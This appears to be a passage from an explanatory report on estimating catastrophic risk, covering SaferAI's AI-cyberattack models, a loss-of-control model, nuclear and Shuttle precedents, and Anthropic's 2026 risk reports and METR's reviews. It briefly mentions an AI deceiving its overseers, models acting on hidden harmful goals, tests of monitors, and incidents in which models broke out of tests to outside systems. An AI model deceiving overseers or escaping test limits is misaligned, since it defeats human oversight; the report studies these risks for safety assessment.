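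The increase comes from dependence between the steps, which means that learning about one step changes the estimate of another. With uncertainty alone, where each step's chance of success is independently either 0.2 or 0.8, the average chance of a successful attack would still be 0.031. With dependence, the second step has a 0.5 chance of success before the attack. If the first step succeeds, the AI model is four times as likely to be strong as weak, so the chance for the second step rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first four steps succeed, the chance for the fifth is about 0.80.

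SaferAI asks experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Success at one step is evidence that the AI model is capable, so experts need to raise their later answers enough to reflect it. An expert who is unsure how capable the model is but answers "50%" five times in a row has probably overlooked the condition that the previous step succeeded.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified because AI abilities tend to improve together. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection.

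Dependence can also lower the estimate. If each of the two routes into the company has a 20% chance of working with a weak AI model and an 80% chance with a strong one, and the attacker is equally likely to have either model, at least one route works 66% of the time. If the routes were independent, each with a 50% chance, that figure would be 75%. When one route fails, the other is more likely to fail too, so a second route helps the attacker less.

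The number of attackers may also depend on the chance of success, since criminals prefer attacks that work. Suppose 50 groups attack if the AI model is weak and 150 if it is strong. The average is still 100 groups, but the expected harm rises from $32.8 million to about $49 million. SaferAI acknowledges that its risk models leave out this link.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Most uncertain quantities have many possible values, and working through every combination by hand becomes impractical. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often each level of harm occurs.

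For the five-step attack, the computer can toss a coin for each step to choose between 0.2 and 0.8. That treats the steps as independent. To represent a shared cause, such as the AI model's hacking ability, it tosses one coin and uses the result for all five steps:

| Steps at 0.8 | Yearly harm | Share of runs with five coins | Share of runs with one coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $64,000 | 3% | 50% |
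| 1 | $256,000 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | $1.0 million | 31% | 0 |
| 3 | $4.1 million | 31% | 0 |
| 4 | $16.4 million | 16% | 0 |
| 5 | $65.5 million | 3% | 50% |
| **Average** | | **$6.25 million** | **$32.8 million** |

If a regulator wanted to know the chance of more than $10 million of harm, the answer would be 19% with five coins and 50% with one. The average can also mislead, because with one coin the expected harm in each run is either trivial or twice the $32.8 million average. The team should therefore report the whole distribution. Running the simulation a million times would make the percentages more precise, but it would not show whether to toss one coin or five.

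In practice, the computer draws from curves fitted to the experts' best guesses and ranges. SaferAI treats a best guess as the most likely value. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a curve whose mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. With values of 10, 20 and 90 groups, the mean is 30. A team that simply used the best guess of 20 would be a third too low. If three of the four factors had the same lopsided shape, multiplying the best guesses would give less than a third of the expected harm.

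In each run, SaferAI takes all the values from one randomly chosen expert, which preserves the dependence that comes from an expert being generally optimistic or pessimistic. Suppose there are five steps, and one expert puts each at 0.2 while another puts each at 0.8. All five values would be 0.8 in about half of the runs, but if an expert were chosen separately for each step, that would happen in only about 1 run in 32. The draws from one expert's ranges are still independent of each other, so the simulation may understate that expert's own uncertainty about the total.

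### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of which quantities affect which others, with probabilities attached. For the five-step attack, the diagram would have a circle for the AI model's hacking ability and an arrow from it to each step. Each step would have a table with a 20% chance of success if the AI model is weak and 80% if it is strong. The computer multiplies the five steps' probabilities for each level of ability and then averages the two results, which gives 0.164.

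The team can also update the network with new evidence. Suppose a strong AI model passes a hacking test 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. Either result changes the estimates for all five steps. If the AI model passes, the probability that it is strong rises from 50% to 90%, and the expected harm rises from $32.8 million to $59 million. If it fails, the expected harm falls to $6.6 million.

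Accounting for links between factors requires many extra estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors have ten pairs that might be linked, while ten factors have 45. A step that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs a table of 2⁵ = 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these probabilities, and their uncertainty about the links could outweigh the benefit of including them.

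If a team suspects that two factors are linked but doesn't know the cause, it can use a copula. Touzet and colleagues describe a copula as a function that keeps each factor's own distribution and separately represents how the factors vary together. The team still has to estimate how strong the link is.

Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, such as attacks that lead companies to improve their defences, which then reduce the attacks. A team can represent such a loop by adding a new set of circles for each month or year, but this again requires more estimates.

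An easy first step is to run the simulation twice, once with independent factors and once with a single shared cause. In the example, the expected harm is $6.25 million with independent factors and $32.8 million with a shared cause. Both are below a threshold of $50 million, so in that case the team can leave the links between factors alone for now. If the threshold is $10 million, it falls between the two estimates, so the decision depends on the links and the team should investigate them before refining anything else.

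Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different structures. Even if the models give very different estimates of the overall risk, the same safeguard may reduce the harm most in all of them. Climate scientists and epidemiologists can average the results of such models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. For AI catastrophes there are no past predictions to base the weights on, so showing the results side by side is more honest than averaging them.

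### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues used these methods to build nine risk models of cyberattacks. The attacks range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to government spies stealing secrets. The other models cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

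The researchers took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or gaining administrator rights. They included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack.

The researchers first estimated a baseline in which attackers get no significant help from AI. Most of the figures came from police, security companies, case studies and other sources covering the previous two or three years. A specialist reviewed each risk model. The data have gaps because victims often don't report attacks and criminals rarely disclose failed ones. The researchers then estimated the same factors for the best AI systems of late 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. At the time, the best systems solved about 55% of the tasks in one benchmark and 12.5% in the other. More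 than a year later, the late 2025 level no longer describes the best AI.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline. The largest increase was for amateur email fraud, because AI could already gather information about victims and write personalised messages. The hypothetical AI raised the expected harm further.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected harm fell. The estimates for both came from SaferAI's simulated experts, since the human panel had covered only ransomware against small companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone can lower the result. Suppose the baseline's low, most likely and high values are 10, 20 and 90, with a mean of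 30. If a simulated expert answers 10, 22 and 34, the most likely value rises, but the mean falls to 22. Because the four factors are multiplied together, a 10% drop in each also lowers the total by 34%.

The two declines are therefore weak evidence that AI made these attackers less dangerous. The seven increases also call for caution, because six of them, like the declines, come only from simulated experts.

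Murray and colleagues then worked out how much each factor contributed to the change. Because the factors are multiplied together, they divided the change in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's increase. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, the harm rises eightfold, or by three doublings. They would attribute one doubling to the number of attackers and two to the chance of success.

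No single factor was the main driver of the increase in risk across all nine scenarios. A policy that only makes individual attacks harder would therefore miss much of the increase in scenarios where AI mainly brings in more attackers. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, partly because the simulated experts expected attackers to worry about the police and to lack the infrastructure for many more attacks. The tactics AI helped most with were getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but this varied a lot between scenarios.

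The uncertainty grew with AI ability in almost every scenario. For ransomware against small companies, the human experts' estimates became increasingly lopsided, and more than three quarters of the simulated results fell below the mean. No single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty, so settling one question, such as the number of attackers, would not narrow the range much.

The true uncertainty is probably wider still. The researchers assumed that defences stay the same and that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. They also asked experts for the average damage per attack, which is hard to judge if a few attacks cause most of it. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks cost $500,000 each and one costs $500 million. The average is about $1 million, as in the first example. With 6.25 successes a year, the $500 million attack happens about once in 160 years but accounts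 for half of the expected harm, which experts would leave out if they thought only of typical attacks.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They consider the results illustrative and better suited to comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. Comparing tactics is reasonable within the scenario that people estimated. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because the simulated experts' narrow ranges lowered the results most where the baseline was most skewed. Adding up the nine results would not give the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, since each describes a narrow type of attack and many types are missing.

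### A model of losing control of AI

Estimating uplift is easier when there is a baseline to multiply. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and tripling it still gives zero, so the assessor has to estimate the number of future attackers directly. Loss of human control over AI has the same problem, because it cannot happen without AI.

A bow-tie model from June 2026 estimates the overall risk of losing control of AI. It assigns each of six threats a probability of arising by 2070, then multiplies that probability by the chance that every safeguard fails. For example, the model gives a 20% chance that an AI deceives the people overseeing it, and failure rates of 60%, 50% and 45% for the three safeguards. The chance of losing control in this way is therefore 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%. Adding the results for the six threats and simulating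 the uncertainty gives a median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

That interval is narrow compared with the range of published expert estimates, which run from about 5% to 80%. This is because the simulation draws every input independently, so high values for some inputs offset low values for others. Setting all the inputs to the bottom of their ranges gives about 4%, and setting them to the top gives about 30%. The safeguards could also fail together, since an AI's ability to deceive its overseers might defeat all three. In the worst case consistent with their separate failure rates, all three fail 45% of the time, and the chance of losing control through deception rises from 2.7% to 9%.

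The inputs have no historical record behind them. For instance, the failure rate for containing an AI is partly inferred from role-playing exercises in which a person playing an AI tried to talk a guard into letting it out. The total is most sensitive to the starting probabilities of the six threats, and varying these moves it between 8.2% and 17.9%. The total is similar to some expert estimates, but this hardly confirms it, since the inputs came from much the same literature.

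The model also seems to combine probability and severity incorrectly. Its formula multiplies severity by the 12.8% chance that humans lose control, which gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. But this figure is presented as the severity if humans do lose control, which suggests that safeguards would prevent most of the harm. Dividing 1.85 by 12.8% gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up the scores of six consequences. A reviewer could find this error with a calculator because the formula and inputs are public.

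The diagram is still useful for seeing which safeguards protect against which threats. But the 12.8% is no more reliable than the judgements behind it, and the narrow interval makes it look much better supported than it is. SaferAI has chosen a more qualitative approach for its own work on loss of control.

### Narrow questions or a direct estimate

Even for cyberattacks, people disagree about whether this much calculation improves the estimate. In an online discussion of the nine risk models, a critic favoured having experts estimate the yearly harm directly, because they can then allow for effects that the formula leaves out.

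The critic pointed out that attackers and defenders react to each other, and that the easiest victims eventually run out. Governments may intervene if losses become very large. Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software, although they may not be able to fix them all in time.

These effects can be as large as the ones in the formula. In the example where AI raised the expected harm to $15.6 million, better defences that halved the chance of one step would reduce the expected harm to $7.8 million. If the number of attackers doubled instead, the expected harm would rise to about $31 million. Even careful estimates of the five steps would not show which change is more likely.

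SaferAI's researchers accepted that treating attacks and defences as fixed was probably their method's biggest weakness, but doubted that experts would account for changes in them better in their heads. To support asking narrow questions, they cited a textbook on expert judgement, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking up a question led to better estimates. They acknowledged that the studies are old and may not apply to AI, and that errors in combining the answers could cancel out the benefit.

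Their stronger argument for the formula was that it helps show where the risk comes from. If a panel says only that the harm will be $50 million, a company can't tell whether to protect its passwords or its backups. The critic agreed that experts should explain their reasoning, with calculations if necessary, so that others could check it. But experts can do this and still adjust the final figure for effects that their calculations omit.

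SaferAI's researchers found that experts agreed more easily on narrow questions. The critic replied that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the steps, and the organiser's formula hides that disagreement. That follows only if the experts all have the same attack in mind, which SaferAI's researchers doubted.

An experiment could show which method predicts better. The organisers would choose about 20 kinds of attack for which insurers will have reliable loss figures within six months, such as ransomware against small hospitals or email fraud against law firms. They would randomly divide experts into two groups and give both the same information about current AI systems and past losses. One group would answer narrow questions, and the organisers would combine the answers with a formula fixed in advance. The other would estimate the total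 losses directly and explain its reasoning. The organisers would then compare both sets of estimates with the real losses, which would include the effects of attackers and defenders adapting. A laboratory test would probably miss those effects.

The organisers would then count how often each group came closer to the actual losses. If the methods were equally good and the 20 results were independent, there would be only about a 4% chance of one group or the other coming closer at least 15 times. At SaferAI's cost of roughly $10,000 per scenario, the narrow questions would cost about $200,000. SaferAI's researchers said they wanted to try both approaches but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

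The experiment should also measure as many of the separate factors as possible, so that if the formula fails, the organisers can find out why. Suppose the experts' narrow answers combine to $10 million but the actual losses are $40 million. The organisers could put the measured number of attacks, success rate and average damage at each step into the same formula. If the result is about $40 million, the experts misjudged the factors. If it is still only $12 million, the formula leaves out something important, and better answers to the narrow questions would not have helped.

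## Checking an assessment before events can test it

Assessors can't check an estimate of catastrophic risk against events in time to act on it, so they have to look for errors in other ways. Early estimates of the risk of disaster for nuclear power and the Space Shuttle show what sort of errors to expect. Experts made these estimates before there was much of a record, and enough time has passed to see how accurate they were.

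### How the 1975 reactor estimates held up

Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, led the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400. His team used fault trees and event trees to estimate that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown each year. They also estimated that a given person's yearly chance of being killed by an accident at any of 100 American plants was less than 1 in 5 billion.

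Critics attacked the study for years. A panel of the American Physical Society objected that the team had counted only deaths within 24 hours of an accident, which left out cancers that might appear years later. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis couldn't tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, but concluded that the range around it should have been much wider. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted many of the criticisms and withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

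Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American plants had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years by then (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one so early was only about 2%. Yet the accident improved the study's reputation. Rasmussen's team had argued that a reactor was more likely to lose its coolant through a small break than a large one, and that operators' mistakes could make an accident much worse. At Three Mile Island, the reactor lost coolant through a small opening, and operators' mistakes made the accident much worse. The commission changed its mind about the method, and in the 1990s every American nuclear plant submitted an analysis of this kind.

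The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at Rasmussen's 1975 rate there should have been about one meltdown. Five reactors melted in the three best-known accidents, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more would be only 0.4% at that rate. But a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, so they are better counted as one accident, and the chance of at least three accidents is 8%, which is low but not extraordinary. Rasmussen's team had also studied American designs, which differ greatly from the reactor at Chernobyl. The United States has had one partial meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one in that time is 22% at Rasmussen's rate.

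The estimate was therefore reasonable for the plants it covered, but probably several times too low for the world. The team had considered tsunamis but treated the risk as negligible, because engineers had to design coastal plants for the largest waves they could expect. The wave at Fukushima was more than twice as high as the plant's engineers had planned for. Checking the team's arithmetic would not have exposed this problem, because it came from an assumption about how well other people would do their jobs.

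### Two answers for the Space Shuttle

NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle were much further apart. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger. He reported that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

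The shuttles flew 135 times and NASA lost two of them, or about 1 in every 68 flights. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was correct, there was a 39% chance of losing at least two. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was correct, the chance was less than 1 in a million. Two losses in 135 flights are too few to determine the rate precisely, since they are compatible with anything from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, but they are more than enough to reject the managers' figure.

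People had good reasons to doubt the managers' estimate long before the last flight. A safety officer had examined nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. One NASA document argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success had to be close to 1. An assessor who receives a very low probability should ask how it was derived, and treat it as an aspiration if there is no derivation.

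### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even careful reasoning may contain a mistake. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that an estimate of a very small probability is no more reliable than the reasoning behind it. They were writing about physicists' assurances that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. The same argument applies to any estimate of a rare catastrophe.

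Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000. The total is then

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the analysts refine their calculation until it gives 1 in a trillion, the total is still about 1 in a million. To lower it they have to make a flaw less likely, or find some other reason to think that the disaster would be rare even if they were wrong.

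Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguished three kinds of mistake in an assessment: those in the theory, those in the model that analysts build from it and those in the calculation. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, shows how serious a mistake in the model can be. Physicists expected an explosion of about 5 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

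Nobody knows the two extra numbers, because there is no count of flawed arguments about catastrophes, and a sceptic could make any risk look large by choosing a big enough chance of error. But an assessor who leaves the numbers out has in effect set the chance of a flaw to zero. A flaw might also have made the estimate too high, but this hardly matters when the estimate is 1 in a billion. Correcting that mistake could lower the risk by at most 1 in a billion, while correcting a mistake in the other direction could raise it by far more.

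Estimates for AI are rarely as low as 1 in a billion, and the arguments behind them are much less secure than those of particle physics. Suppose an assessment puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall estimate is then about 1 in 900. To lower the estimate to 1 in 5,000, the team would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to about 1%, which is hard for a long argument. If the conclusion depends on six claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being sound, there is an 11% chance that at least one is wrong.

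A second argument helps most if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If one flaw in ten comes from an assumption they share, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as high.

### Checks that need no catastrophe

The cheapest check is a sensitivity analysis, in which the team changes its inputs and sees how much the result moves. Here is an invented estimate of how often attackers using an AI model would cause a large infrastructure failure. The best guesses give 40 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.05 failures a year:

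| Quantity | Best guess | Plausible range | Failures a year across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 40 | 20 to 80 | 0.025 to 0.10 |
| Share that get in | 5% | 4% to 6% | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Share of those that reach vital equipment | 10% | 2% to 30% | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| Chance that emergency measures fail | 25% | 20% to 50% | 0.04 to 0.10 |

If the limit is 0.12 failures a year, the third quantity is the only one that can raise the estimate above it alone, which happens when the share exceeds 24%. The team should spend its next month on that number rather than on the share of groups that get in. It should also test changes to several inputs at once. With 80 groups and a 50% chance that emergency measures fail, the estimate is 0.20, although neither change alone would raise it above the limit.

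Teams can do the same with an argument in words by removing each piece of evidence in turn and asking whether the conclusion still holds. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) criticised Anthropic for supporting one claim with test results, impressions from early use and the model's similarity to older models without indicating which mattered most. Without that information, a reader who learns that a test was faulty can't tell whether the claim still holds.

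A sensitivity analysis covers only what is already in the model. Rasmussen's team could have varied the failure rate of every pump and valve without learning anything about the risk from tsunamis.

A team can test many parts of a risk model even when it cannot test the whole. If an assessment assumes that a monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions, the team can plant 200 harmless imitations of such actions and count how many the monitor misses. It should miss about two if the assumption is right. If it misses ten, the true miss rate is probably between 2% and 9%, and every estimate that relied on the 1% needs correcting.

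Searches for past incidents need this kind of test too. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins by its models, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR. The first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

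Finding the four known incidents again is some evidence that the wider search works. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the actual search also knew what these four looked like. They could learn more by planting a few dozen made-up incidents of different kinds, written by someone who hasn't seen the search instructions.

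Another check is to have two teams model the same risk separately. In 1982 the company Science Applications used near misses at American nuclear plants to estimate how often a reactor core would suffer severe damage, and concluded that Rasmussen's probabilities were too low. The nuclear industry's own safety institute replied that the company's figures were too high by a factor of 30. Someone who read only one of these analyses could not have seen how much the answer depended on the analyst.

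Jackson and colleagues warn that when two teams assess the same risk separately, their results are hard to compare if they use different structures, such as an event tree and a Bayesian network. The teams can make comparison easier by agreeing beforehand on the exact harm, the period and a few intermediate quantities that both will report. If one team estimates a risk of 1 in 500 and the other 1 in 20,000, they can then see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about the defences. If their estimates agree, both could still be wrong, since the teams may have relied on the same benchmark or the same specialists.

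Back-testing means using a model to predict events that have already happened. There are no past catastrophes to test against, but the same model can often be used to predict smaller harms. A team that estimates how often AI-assisted attackers will black out a region can also use its formula to estimate the number of lesser intrusions last year, using only information from before that year. If the formula predicts 30 and there were 300, nobody should trust its figure for blackouts. A good result is less informative than a bad one, because blacking out a region may require skills that lesser intrusions don't.

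Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe saw a practical obstacle in how widely sources differ on the damage they report. If one source puts last year's losses at $20 million and another at $200 million, almost any model's prediction will match one of them. Counts of events are usually a better target than losses. The team should also choose its source before it sees the prediction. Another problem is that the AI panellists' training data may include accounts of the events.

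Near misses can also help check an assessment. Suppose an assessment implies that AI agents will reach outside systems during tests about once in ten years, and then four such incidents come to light in one year. If the incidents were independent, the chance of this at the assessed rate would be about 1 in 260,000. But all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built, and each time a faulty setup had left the test connected to the internet. Like the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima, they are closer to one event than to several. One event in a year has a 10% chance at the assessed rate, which is a reason to re-examine the estimate but not to discard it.

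### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

Anthropic's risk reports show how these problems arise in a real assessment of AI. In the first, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models then in use posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic published its first full report in February 2026. It rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that individuals or small groups would use them to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from new kinds of weapons as low but substantially uncertain. These ratings are hard to test because they don't give probabilities. If a company assigns a probability of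 1 in 1,000 to each of 100 events and ten happen, it was wrong. If it had only called the risk of each event "very low", the company and its critics could still disagree about whether it was wrong.

In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that it did so because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it still thought its own arguments would probably support "very low". Senior people inside the company disagreed about the change. Anthropic was right to let the incidents affect the rating, even if its arguments still seemed to hold, because the incidents were evidence about how reliable such arguments are. A company that sees models behave in ways it had thought unlikely should raise its estimate of the chance that it has made other mistakes, even if it can't yet find them. The flawed-argument calculation uses the same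 reasoning.

Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Saturated tests provide less evidence about a model, so uncertainty grows, and a risk rating that accounts for uncertainty should rise too.

The other change concerned biological weapons. On the contractor platforms, a safeguard meant to block dangerous requests did not work from May 2025 to April 2026. The failure lasted eleven months partly because the setting that disabled the safeguard also turned off the records that would have revealed the problem. It had not been fixed when Anthropic published its February report, and Anthropic now thinks the risk that month was low rather than very low.

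After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search all the conversations from that period, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate attempts to test the models. People read those 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clear misuse. This is reassuring about the conversations the model marked, but less so about those it did not mark, unless Anthropic knows how often the model misses a dangerous conversation.

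A simple monthly test would have shortened the gap. If staff use every platform to send a harmless request that should trigger the safeguard, they will discover a complete failure within about a month. Reasoning about how well the safeguard works would not have revealed that it was switched off.

A single failure is also evidence about the other safeguards. Suppose the company's checks are equally likely to be good or poor, and each safeguard has a 1% chance of being off without anyone knowing if the checks are good and a 10% chance if they are poor. Before anyone inspects a safeguard, the chance that it is off is 5.5%. If the first one inspected is off, the chance that the checks are poor rises to 91%, and the chance that the next safeguard is off rises to 9.2%. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about its own safeguards.

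### What outside reviewers agreed with and what they rejected

METR has reviewed these reports since the trial run. It sorts its objections by how much they matter. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant one creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting that conclusion, and a critical one probably does affect it. The reviewers had very different access from one review to the next:

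| Review | What METR could see | The risk | The support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Full report, internal documents, interviews | Agreed that it was very low | Mostly adequate |
| May 2026, automated research | Full report and some other internal material | Agreed that it was very low | Inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Agreed, as a best guess, that it was low | Too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence |
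| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed that it was low | Too confident that a warning threshold had not been crossed |

In the first review, METR's questions led to changes before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The reviewers' questions included how Anthropic checked its monitors and whether any employee had formally complained about the report. Their main remaining disagreement was over whether a model could act on harmful goals without writing down any reasoning about them. The reviewers thought this was possible, but unlikely to create a large risk with a model of that ability.

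The review of May 2026 is the clearest case of a correct conclusion with weak support. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model in February, was far from automating research. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that people's answers to such surveys are often badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even unanimous answers from a small sample prove little. If 15 employees all say that a model can't replace a researcher, up to 18% of their colleagues could still think that it can.

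METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but AI could speed up research dangerously well before that. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Someone deciding in February didn't have that evidence. A reader who saw only METR's agreement would therefore think better of the February assessment than METR did.

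Companies revise their reports in response to criticism, so reviewers have to decide which version to judge. METR (2026) reviewed both the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It also published two reviews of the section on automated research, and recommends reading the one on the original text. The original better shows how well the company assesses risk without help, though the revised version may be a more accurate guide to the risk itself.

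In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted "low" as their best guess of the risk, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

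Those reasons affect whether the risk will stay low. If it is low because safeguards work, it may stay low as models improve, provided the safeguards improve too, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough, it will rise as soon as they are. The reviewers also relied on Anthropic's account of itself, so they could find weak reasoning in the report but not facts its writers had left out or never knew. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, although it removed nothing.

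METR had much better access for the November review, and it found that small differences in wording can matter. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets its threshold for research dramatically accelerated by AI when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

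The figure 1.97 is below 2, but the difference is meaningless if the uncertainty is much larger. If the typical error is 0.4, there is a 47% chance that the true value is above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that July's models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, but that the risk of catastrophe was still low. By November, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had crossed it. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it might be about to meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

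Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their work. That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk under review. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on missing evidence. But METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion.

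Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements without seeing the basis for them. Companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If the evidence must stay secret, a second group of reviewers could study it without seeing METR's conclusions. The public would then learn whether two groups of experts interpret it the same way.

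Anthropic also had a Claude model, a reviewer with almost unlimited access but no independence, compare a draft of the misalignment section with internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes the model produced a review that called the section largely faithful but said part of it was more reassuring than the full record justified. The review also criticized Anthropic for removing every mention of an informative incident when a general description would have been possible. The company called the criticisms fair and published anyway. A check like this is quick enough to repeat for every draft, and it can find omissions that reviewers with only the report would miss. However, Claude was assessing the risk from Claude models, so its failure to raise a problem is hardly evidence that there is none.

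### When to assess again

An assessment describes a particular model with particular safeguards, and companies can change either within weeks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, is dated 7 April, less than two months after the February report. In late April, METR examined the February report's section on automated research and noted that neither that section nor METR's review applied to the newer model.

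Some companies try to extend an assessment by stating which later models it covers. Anthropic did this in its trial run, and METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.1 was similar enough to Opus 4 for the conclusions to apply to it. This avoids repeating the work after small changes, but someone has to measure the similarity, and in this case the public could not see the relevant details.

METR (2026) prefers regular assessments of a whole company to one for each model it releases. The most capable models may work inside a company for months before release, or may never leave it, so an assessment tied to a release can come too late. Regular assessments need some exceptions, though, because a great deal can happen between them. A company should start a new one early, or at least revise the part affected, if:

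- a new model improves on a test by more than an amount the company fixed in advance;
- the company gives its models new powers, such as access to important systems with less human review;
- a safeguard fails, or turns out never to have been working;
- something happens that the assessment treated as very unlikely, even if it did no harm;
- a test on which the conclusion depends becomes saturated.

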